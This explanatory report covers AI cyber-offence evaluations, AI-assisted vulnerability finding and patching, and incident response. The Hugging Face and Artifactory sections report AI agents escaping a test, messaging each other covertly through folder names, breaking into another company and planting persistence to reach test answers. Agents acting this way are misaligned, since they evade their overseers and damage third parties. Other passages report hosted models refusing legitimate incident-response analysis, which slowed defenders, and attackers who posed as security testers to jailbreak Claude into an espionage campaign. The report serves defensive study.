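AISI measures the same skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for models to attack. In a range called The Last Ones, taking over a small company's network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, from December 2026, covers a much harder range, Zero Energy.

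| Range | Month | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
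| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The exact counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The Zero Energy cyber range comes closest to testing what a checklist would miss. The builders of the earlier ranges planted flaws for the models to find, but here they left no deliberate way in and secured the network as well as they could, with help from a specialist company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models started without any login and had to obtain a stored form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own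 tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A wrongly configured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore a poor measure of whether they could have got in from outside. The router error is also a good example of what a test can reveal, because it had remained through five months of design and building.

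The network was also unusually small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems, and AISI had switched off one Windows protection for technical reasons. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' skill at attack, but not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

None of these ranges had people watching for intruders. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody, human or AI, to respond to an alert. The results can't show whether a model would finish before someone stopped it. Suppose a security team has a constant chance p of catching and removing the intruder in each hour. An attack that needs t hours then succeeds with probability (1 − p)^t. If p is 1 per cent, an attack of 15.4 hours succeeds about 86 per cent of the time. If p is 10 per cent, it succeeds about 20 per cent of the time, and an attack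 of 42.6 hours only about 1 per cent. A real attacker might work more quietly, or do enough damage early on, but the example shows how much the outcome depends on p, which the ranges don't measure.

AISI's attack on its own platform gives a little evidence about detection. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the models' activity, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a caution from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, that the Zero Energy result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

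### When the basics are missing

Haigh also told organisations to take services off the internet if they don't need to be there, repair flaws within hours, protect administrators' accounts and keep tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this was new. If most intruders get in through gaps that such a list would close, companies might gain more from working through the list than from a penetration test that chains minor findings together, and they would lose little by using an AI that refused to attack anything.

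Evidence on how breaches begin partly supports this. Verizon (2026) found in its annual report that 31 per cent of data breaches started with the exploitation of a software flaw, a method that overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. The share was 20 per cent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The new figures cover more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025 (Positive Technologies, *Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026).

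Many organisations are slow to repair flaws that they could easily look up without a penetration test. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and the organisations surveyed had fully repaired only 26 per cent of those on it. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days (Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*) to 43 days (OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026*). Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to these delays than to attackers' use of AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

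A company that leaves most of the flaws on its list unrepaired may still need a penetration test to decide which to repair first, because a chain like the clinic's shows which are dangerous to leave. Verizon's percentages also describe only how intruders got in, while the clinic lost its records through what the intruder could reach once inside. The other 69 per cent of breaches began in some other way. Better login protection would prevent some of these, but the Co-op would have passed a checklist item such as "the help desk checks callers' identity", because its help desk did check.

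A checklist and a test can overlap, as they did on the university network. The professionals got in partly through outdated servers and default or weak passwords, which any list of basics would cover. The university had such a list, but the testers found places where it had not worked. For an organisation with a long backlog, repairing known flaws is probably worth more than another test, so it loses little if its AI won't attack. An organisation that has dealt with the basics loses more, because its remaining weaknesses are less likely to be on any list.

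Verizon's data predate the newest AI models. Attack chains that once took a skilled team days to find may come to take so little effort that ordinary criminals look for them too. If so, checklists will prevent a smaller share of breaches than these figures suggest.

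## Can flaws be found, confirmed and fixed without building an attack?

Every flaw on a scanner's list of known flaws was once unreported. Someone had to find it, confirm that it was real, rank it against other flaws awaiting repair, and fix it. These four jobs require different amounts of reasoning about attacks, so an AI that can't or won't build attacks may do some of them well and others badly.

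The imaginary photo viewer copies a picture's caption into memory without checking its length. Finding the flaw means noticing the missing check. Confirming it means showing that a long caption can reach the faulty line. Ranking it means working out what a stranger would gain by sending such a picture, which might be a crash or control of the computer. Fixing it means adding the check and then making sure that no other picture gets round it.

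### Finding

Finding a flaw can take very little reasoning about attacks. A programmer can write down a rule, such as "never copy text without comparing its length with the space available", and look for every line that breaks it. The programmer doesn't have to imagine who might exploit those lines. Some tools, such as fuzzers, involve no reasoning at all and just feed a program millions of random inputs to see if it crashes.

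Language models can also find flaws by checking whether code follows rules. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used the model to search widely used software for flaws. In FFmpeg, a library that many video services rely on, the model found a counter that could grow too large for the table where the program recorded it. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years, and ordinary videos never push the counter near that high. An analyst could find it with arithmetic, by checking whether every number fits the space set aside for it.

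Rules of this kind don't help when the code runs smoothly but lets in the wrong person. A login page that admits someone without a password doesn't crash, so an analyst has to know whom the page should keep out to spot the flaw. Carlini and colleagues say fuzzers struggle with such flaws because the program never does anything obviously forbidden. Mythos Preview found several ways to bypass logins completely.

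Other flaws can be found only by assuming that an attack is already under way. The Firefox browser handles web pages in a sandboxed process with few permissions, while a more trusted process does the sensitive work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists a case in which the sandboxed process could send the trusted one an image to decode. This is dangerous only if an attacker has already taken over the sandboxed process and also knows of a flaw in the image decoder, so an analyst who never considered such an attacker would have no reason to report it.

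Attack reasoning also helps decide where to look first. Anthropic's staff had the model grade each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws, with the highest grades for code that reads raw data from the internet or checks logins. Without the grades, the model could still have searched the same files, but in a worse order.

### Confirming

A false positive is a report of a flaw that does not exist. Somebody has to read the code to find that out, and in open-source software this is usually a maintainer, who looks after the project. Mozilla points out that asking a language model to find a "problem" costs almost nothing, while answering the report is slow and expensive.

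The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had this trouble for some time. They had paid rewards for reports of security flaws since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), project leader Daniel Stenberg announced that the rewards would end on 31 January. The maintainers had received seven reports within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project to scrap its rewards*. Stenberg complained that worthless reports took a mental toll and were sometimes slow to disprove (quoted in LWN's *Stenberg: The end of the curl bug-bounty program*).

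He had tried other remedies first. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little.

Stenberg attributed the problem to people in his later account to LWN, and he doesn't blame AI itself. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. The project still welcomes valid reports, but it said in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* that rewards gave people too strong a reason to invent problems.

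A proof of concept lets a maintainer reject a bad report much faster. Suppose a maintainer needs three hours to check a report by reading the code, and one report in 20 is real. The maintainer then spends 60 hours checking reports for each real flaw. If every report came with a file that was supposed to crash the program, and running the file took five minutes, the maintainer could discard the 19 bad reports and study the good one in under five hours.

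Mozilla's results changed in much the same way. In its early experiments, models such as GPT-4 read risky code and reported what looked wrong, but this produced too many false positives for wide use. In the later system, the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected flaw, so it can drop those the test doesn't confirm.

In early 2026, Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 Firefox files and sent Mozilla a first large batch of 112 reports. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Firefox's engineers said they trusted them because the reports included minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and suggested repairs. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 were real bugs. They credit this to AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory, so nobody has to rely on the model's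 judgement.

A real bug may have nothing to do with security. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude found, but only 22 were security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

Confirming a flaw therefore takes more attack reasoning than finding it, because the model has to work out how an outsider's input could reach the faulty line of code. Looking for a way out of Firefox's sandbox takes still more. Mozilla lets the model rewrite the sandboxed part of the browser to behave as though an attacker controlled it, and the model then tries to break into the trusted process from there.

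These attempts also gave Mozilla evidence that one of its safeguards was working. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by the same method, and Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block that method altogether. Its engineers later saw in the logs that the model had tried the method many times and failed. A tool that only looked for broken rules would not have produced this evidence.

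A flaw is harder to confirm without an attack when it doesn't cause a crash. To prove that a login page can be bypassed, the tester logs in without a password, which is also what an attacker wants to do. The proof of concept is then almost the same as the exploit, as it was for the test call to the help desk.

### Ranking

Mozilla rates the severity of flaws without much reasoning about attacks, and it generally doesn't build exploits to do so. If a test case makes the browser misuse memory in certain familiar ways, Mozilla assumes somebody could exploit the flaw with enough effort and rates it high. It lowers the rating to moderate if the victim would have to take unusual and complicated steps. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, of which Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low.

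Mozilla gives two reasons for this policy. An engineer who tries to exploit a flaw and fails may wrongly conclude that it is harmless, and the time is better spent finding and fixing more flaws. But the policy means fixing many flaws. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. A project with three volunteers would need some way to choose among 180 flaws with the same rating.

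Building an exploit can help with that choice. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. Carlini and colleagues say that reading the code might have led them to expect a standard protection to stop anyone exploiting it. The model wrote a working exploit, which showed that the protection didn't cover that part of the system and that a stranger on the internet could take complete control of the machine.

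Failing to build an attack is much weaker evidence than succeeding. Opus 4.6 could exploit only one of the Firefox flaws it had found, and not reliably, but the next month Mythos Preview exploited four. A maintainer who had ranked the flaws by Opus 4.6's attempts would have put nearly all of them at the bottom of the list.

Ratings by human experts can go out of date as well. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested models on 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had patched. Microsoft had rated 14 of them as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of the 14, and for one rated "unlikely" it then took full control of the machine. That takeover contradicts Microsoft's rating, but most of the 13 results don't, because a crash is not yet a working exploit.

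Models may be fairly good at rating the severity of the flaws they find. Human contractors checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and chose the same severity as the model for 89 per cent of them. But Anthropic sends contractors the flaws that look most serious, so the figure may not hold for the rest.

### Does skill at finding bring skill at exploiting?

A model that was good at finding and fixing flaws but bad at exploiting them could give defenders most of what they need while being little use to criminals. Several tests have scored these abilities separately.

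*BountyBench* (2025) took 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards and set AI agents three tasks for each: detect the flaw, exploit it and patch it. The agents' successful patches would have earned $14,793.50 in rewards, but their successful detections would have earned only $5,825. The researchers put no price on exploitation, since companies pay for reports and repairs.

The higher patching total doesn't show that the agents were better at defence than attack. Detecting flaws is defence work too, and the agents did less well at it. Patching starts with a flaw that somebody has already reported, while detection requires finding one. The reward for reporting a flaw may also differ from the reward for repairing it, so the totals aren't success rates.

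Anthropic's Firefox tests give a more direct comparison between finding flaws and exploiting them. Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Ben Asher and colleagues then gave the model these flaws and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and both successes were on a test version of the browser without its sandbox. They concluded that defenders had the advantage for now, but thought it unlikely to last very long.

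A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported 181 working exploits by Mythos Preview on the same set of flaws. This number counts successful attempts, most of which repeated the same attack. Anthropic says in the model's system card (a document about a new model's abilities and risks) that it ran 250 attempts, starting from 50 groups of crashes, again without the sandbox. Nearly every success used the same two flaws, whichever group the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two, the share of attempts that ended in a full exploit fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the card's charts.

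Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting the two easiest flaws and somewhat better at the others. In this test, each model was unable to exploit most of the flaws it could find.

Xiao and colleagues measured the step from proof of concept to exploit on 18 published Firefox patches. They gave each model a patch and asked it to identify the flaw it fixed, crash the unpatched version, and then turn the crash into an exploit. They switched off the models' safeguards and again tested only the part of the browser that runs web pages' code.

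| Model | Flaws with a proof of concept | Flaws with an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 of 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 |

Opus 4.8 turned 2 of its 11 crashes into exploits, and Mythos Preview turned 8 of 14. On the Windows flaws, where the models had no source code, Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 18 crashes and 8 exploits. The gap between crashes and exploits had narrowed a great deal by June 2026 but had not closed. It also varies between companies' models. On a test of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's engine for running web pages' code, Mythos Preview reached full control on 21 with occasional hints, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 2, according to The Decoder.

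A gap like this can appear even if finding and exploiting a flaw take the same skill, because an exploit takes more steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proof of concept takes two steps and an exploit takes ten. A model with a 70 per cent chance of getting each step right would produce a proof of concept 49 per cent of the time and an exploit 3 per cent of the time. For a model with a 95 per cent chance, the figures would be 90 and 60 per cent. The first model would seem useful mainly for defence and the second dangerous, even though they differ only in how often they make mistakes.

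Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. They attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at patching. Opus 4.6 shows that a model can be very useful to defenders before it can exploit much, but if they are right, this is a stage that models pass through. It remains unclear whether a developer could keep a stronger model at that stage by training the exploit skill out of it.

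Even Opus 4.6 reasoned about attacks, since it confirmed the flaws it found in Firefox with inputs that crashed the browser. Its results suggest that defenders can often do without an exploit, but they give little evidence about whether a proof of concept is also unnecessary. Anthropic also classed the search for flaws as a lower risk than exploit development, and it intended its filters to block many or most requests for exploit development in its generally available models.

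The Firefox patch test also shows that defence work can help attackers directly. A patch contains no attack, but anyone who compares the old and new code can see where the flaw was. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla had published the patch for that flaw 18 days before it released the repaired browser.

### Fixing

DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to test how well AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the winners in August 2025. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of open-source C and Java code. Trail of Bits (2025), a security company whose system came second, says that teams scored points for finding flaws, proving they existed and patching them correctly, and also for speed and accuracy.

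DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that the systems together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). A patch took 45 minutes on average. Computing and model usage cost $359,000, or about $152 per successful task. DARPA has also published rates of 86 and 68 per cent, which fit a total of 63, the number of challenges mentioned in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The comparable figures at the semifinal a year earlier were 37 and 25 per cent.

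The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. They patched 11, all in Java, including three without a proof of concept. DARPA counted those three too, and it treated a proof of concept and a patch as separate successes, so a system could get credit for a repair without showing an attack. Three patches are too few to tell whether repairs made this way are any worse. DARPA saw signs that finding a flaw may help a system patch it where other ways of generating code struggle. The finalists later searched real software for a further prize and had found 83 flaws by the following March, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

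A count of patches is only as reliable as the test used to accept them. The usual test runs the original proof of concept against the patched program to check whether the attack still works, then runs the project's ordinary tests to check whether anything else has broken. Ben Asher and colleagues recommend both checks, but describe passing them as only the minimum requirement. *PatchIsland* (2026) gives the example of a patch that stops the attack by removing an important function but leaves the cause of the flaw in place.

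Human programmers get patches wrong too. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites a study by Li and colleagues which found that about 7 per cent of security patches did not fully fix the flaw and another 5 per cent introduced new flaws.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes an incomplete fix that lasted for years. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives (files that bundle other files together) into a folder. A malicious archive could use file names that led out of the folder, and so write files elsewhere on the computer. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's location began with the folder's location. But the check compared characters, so it would treat a neighbouring folder called "photos2" as part of "photos". The original attack no longer worked, so running it again would have made the repair look successful.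 The developers corrected the check in 2025.

Finding the second hole required asking what could still get past the new check. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that automates this. One AI agent writes a proof of concept from a description of the flaw, and another edits the program until the proof of concept fails. The first agent then attacks the repaired program by trying to use the same flaw in a different way. Each attack that works becomes a permanent test, and the agents continue for up to four rounds.

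A separate program, rather than either agent, decides who has won. It runs every attack and records whether the attack worked, failed or gave no clear result. The third outcome is necessary because attacks also fail against software that won't start, so the repairing agent could otherwise "fix" a flaw by breaking the software. The system also stops the attacking agent from weakening the code and the repairing agent from deleting the tests.

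A test of the system on 101 known flaws used Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker got past a patch that had stopped the original proof of concept. With models from three other companies, the share ranged from 31 to 47 per cent. Some of these second attacks may have been minor variations on the first, since the system rejected exact repeats but didn't check how different a new attack was.

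To score the finished patches, the researchers wrote separate attacks that neither agent saw. They split these attacks into those that the developers' official patch stops and those that still get past it. The table shows the average share that the AI's patches blocked.

| What the AI had when it wrote the patch | Attacks the official patch stops | Attacks the official patch misses |
|---|---|---|
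| A description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| The description and a proof of concept | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Both, and repeated attacks on its own patches | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Having a proof of concept made only a small difference, which could have been chance. Attacking the patches made a larger difference, especially against attacks that the official patch misses, and it never lowered a score. The projects' developers had themselves later closed 14 of the holes that the researchers found in official patches.

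Requiring a proof of concept also had drawbacks. For two flaws, the attacking agent failed to write a working one, so the system produced no patch. For another, the repairing agent concentrated on the one route the proof of concept used, while the AI that had seen only a description repaired more routes.

In the first row of the table, the AI couldn't build and run an attack, but it could still think about attackers as it wrote the patch. The description already traced how an outsider's input could reach the dangerous operation. The row therefore doesn't show the effect of a strict ban on attack reasoning, which would presumably hurt results more.

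The researchers were also testing their own system on attacks they had written. All the flaws were public, so the models may have seen some of the official patches in training. But the researchers' scoring caught errors that a weaker test had missed. A rival tool, LoopRepair, checked each patch against a single crashing input and reported success on 30 of 40 flaws. The researchers could score its patches for 39 of those flaws, and only ten blocked every attack that the official patch stops.

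The full system cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for a single attempt from the description. When tested against attacks that the official patch stops, it did as well as the single attempt on 81 of the 101 flaws, better on 17 and worse on three. A developer cannot know beforehand which flaws the full system will handle better.

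## Why does incident response need the attacker's plan?

Repairing a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. Incident responders have to do that, and the attack may still be going on while they work. A threat modeller has to imagine every possible attacker, but responders have to work out what one particular attacker has done, wants and will do next, usually in a hurry and from incomplete records.

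### From traces to a plan

Responders detect an intrusion, determine its scope, contain it, remove the intruder and restore the systems. Suppose an impostor has persuaded a help desk to move an employee's second authentication factor to a new phone. The company's records show the reset, a login from an unfamiliar city, a search of the employee's mailbox for "payroll" and a large download, each of which also happens in employees' ordinary work.

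To detect the intrusion, someone has to see that the events are connected. Suppose an intrusion is under way on one day in 1,000, and each event is five times as likely on those days as on others. One event alone raises the probability of an intrusion from 0.1 to about 0.5 per cent, which is too low to justify waking anyone. All four events together, if they are otherwise independent, raise it to about 38 per cent. The factor of five is an estimate of how intruders behave, so whoever sets it has to reason about attacks.

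To determine the scope, responders ask what the impostor could reach from the account and where someone interested in payroll would look, and they check those places first. If the records have a gap, they have to consider what the impostor could have done during it.

Containment can fail if the steps come in the wrong order. If the company changes the password first, an impostor who still has the registered phone may be able to use it to reset the password again. The company needs to remove the phone, end any open sessions and change the password at nearly the same time. Acting early on one account can also prompt the intruder to switch to another that nobody has found yet, while waiting gives the intruder more time to steal. To weigh these risks, responders have to estimate what access the intruder has and how they will use it. They also have to discuss the response somewhere the intruder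 can't listen, since the group in the FBI and CISA advisory often joins its victims' incident calls.

To remove the intruder, responders have to find every foothold, such as a second account or a hidden program that would let the intruder back in. If there are four footholds and the responders have a 90 per cent chance of finding each, they find all four only about 66 per cent of the time. A backup made after the intruder arrived may also contain a foothold, so the company has to know when the intrusion began before choosing which backup to restore.

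### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, published *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026. It describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into the machines that run the company's live service. The attacker turned out to be a group of agents running on OpenAI's models. The agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and were looking for the test's answers.

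The agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's processing machines reveal secrets and run the agents' commands. They then collected credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) and spread through several internal groups of machines over a weekend. OpenAI's technical report on the incident adds that the agents ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

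AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, but detection took time. The company's monitoring system uses a language model to separate security alerts that suggest an attack from routine ones, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several monitoring tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them soon enough. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the incident, says in an article for the training organisation SANS that the agents' early probes were each too minor to trigger escalation. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

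The responders then had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. They used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, identify traces of the attacker, list the credentials it had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

They had first tried to do this analysis with frontier models (the most capable available) hosted by commercial providers. It involved submitting large numbers of real attack commands and payloads (the code an attacker delivers to do damage), and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* points out that a payload looks the same whichever of them submits it. According to noze, the models that refused included Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

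The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. No provider's filter blocked the work, and the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company.

The blocked work mattered for working out what had been stolen. The agents had split up, scrambled and compressed much of the data they sent out. A plain search of the logs found only 25 per cent of the stolen secrets, and the team found four times as many after working out the key and reproducing the encoding. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's statement that GLM-5.2 helped it decipher most of the scrambled payloads. Replacing only the credentials found by the plain search would have left most of the stolen ones working. A company could avoid this by replacing every credential that might be affected,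 and Hugging Face did begin a wider replacement as a precaution.

The agents had also left themselves several ways back in. They had self-restarting programs on eleven machines and a key that let them join the company's private network from outside. They had stolen a second key, which the company used to sign identity tokens, the short-lived passes that its machines use to identify themselves to one another. With that key the agents could issue valid tokens, so cancelling the stolen tokens would not have kept them out. The responders had to understand what the signing key was for to know that they also had to replace it.

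The last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face says it closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, but doesn't say in what order. The order matters because, if Hugging Face had put new credentials on a processing machine before closing the flaws, the agents could have read them the same way they read the old ones. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI called on 20 July to ask Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, but Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

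To recover, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Lee explains that the agents had scattered test code around the systems, which the responders couldn't tell from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). He thinks rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack from evidence that the agents may have partly made up. Rebuilding also requires less reasoning about the attacker, although it doesn't stop them from using a stolen key from outside the rebuilt systems.

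Hugging Face was partly wrong about the attacker. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company thought it had caught the attack before the humans who started it got involved, but no human had ordered it (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face later concluded that the agents wanted the test's answers, partly because the five customer datasets they had opened seemed to include them. By then it had already contained the attack, and it had done so before OpenAI got in touch to explain where the attack came from. The responders needed to know the agents' route, stolen credentials and footholds, but not their purpose.

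### A repair that missed the aim

The attackers' purpose mattered more when OpenAI responded to an earlier break-in by its own agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

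On 4 July, the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders then found that somebody had gained administrator access to it. Over the next two days, OpenAI took the compromised copy offline, kept its contents as evidence, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted what agents could ask Artifactory to do. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

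By the next day, agents had a new way to exchange messages, using folder names instead of file contents. They also got onto the internet through Artifactory again, using a different flaw, and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had believed the problem was fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says the leaders responsible for incident response had not known about the agents' message board or understood its importance.

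The agents were using Artifactory to look for material for their tasks. OpenAI's repairs would have made sense against an intruder who wanted control of Artifactory, but after them the agents still had a reason to get out, and Artifactory still had a connection to the internet. If the responders had asked what the agents were after, they might have looked for other ways out through Artifactory, though they might not have found the second flaw, since nobody knew about it yet. Keeping the tests switched off would have stopped the agents without any of this reasoning, but OpenAI would have had to go without the tests for longer.

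### What the refusals cost

At Hugging Face, the refusals delayed the team and forced it to use a different model. Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, wrote in August 2026 that the switch had delayed the response, but no source gives the length of the delay. Hugging Face said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and its disclosure already described the log analysis. The refusals, the switch and most of the analysis therefore probably took place within about four days, so the delay itself was shorter than that.

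Chertoff Group cites an AISI finding that the substitute, GLM-5.2, was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, about four to seven months behind the best closed models. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Most defenders would have found it harder to switch models. Hugging Face's business involves working with open-weight models, whereas Talos says that other organisations may wait months for suitable hardware and often lack the staff to run it. A ban could also make the substitute unavailable. In July, the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*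 (2026) points out that if the United States had already barred Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that had refused.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the analysis takes eight hours with a model and 72 hours by hand. The team loses an hour to refusals before giving up on the hosted model, and needs six more hours to set up a substitute if it hasn't prepared one. The last column assumes the attacker is still active and works at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack's busiest day, when 7,677 actions were recorded, or about 320 an hour.

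| Defender's position | Hours to finish the analysis | Delay in hours | Attacker's actions during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted model doesn't refuse | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A substitute is ready | 9 | 1 | 320 |
| The team sets up a substitute during the incident | 15 | 7 | 2,240 |
| No substitute is available | 73 | 65 | 20,800 |

In this example, a defender without a substitute loses about nine times as many hours as one who sets up a model during the incident. The attacker could carry out more actions in those 65 hours than the agents did in their whole campaign. If the responders have already shut the attacker out, the last column falls to zero, but they still take longer to find out which credentials to replace.

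Cisco Talos calls this kind of loss a "safety penalty" and advises companies to measure how often their models refuse. It suggests several remedies, including software that automatically sends refused requests to a model the company controls. Its argument rests on the Hugging Face case, and it gives no refusal rate of its own. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends using both local and hosted models, depending on the job. She teaches a course on local models for this kind of investigation.

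Refusals also affected OpenCode, which makes a popular open-source coding agent. On 17 October, it confirmed a breach of its Console, where users can store their access keys for AI models. The breach affected 1.4 per cent of Console users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. Co-founder Dax Raad said attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours while his team used AI agents to defend them. UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says models began refusing to help when analysing malicious code. OpenCode later got access to Daybreak Blue, a verified access scheme run by OpenAI, which Raad said helped the investigation.

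The account of the refusals comes from Raad, and the delay is again unknown. But OpenCode was under sustained attack, when delays are most likely to matter. The security company Safeguard advised OpenCode's users to create new keys before cancelling the old ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This order keeps a user's own programs running, but thieves can keep using an exposed key until the user cancels it. Some users reported unauthorised charges of more than $1,000.

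### Attackers who pose as defenders

Looser filters would help incident responders, but also anyone able to pose as one. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA on 22 July, attackers in recent breaches tricked AI models by presenting the work as defensive, and this has made AI companies wary of easing their safeguards.

In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, the operators claimed to be cybersecurity staff and told Claude it was helping with a security test, according to UNIAN's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on Anthropic's disclosure. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

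These attackers posed as penetration testers, who ask a model to attack something. Neither account describes anyone posing as an incident responder, who would usually ask the model to explain an attack that has already happened. Such explanations would probably help a criminal less. But a criminal who had obtained another group's malicious program could still ask how it works and then adapt it, or ask what traces their own program leaves behind.

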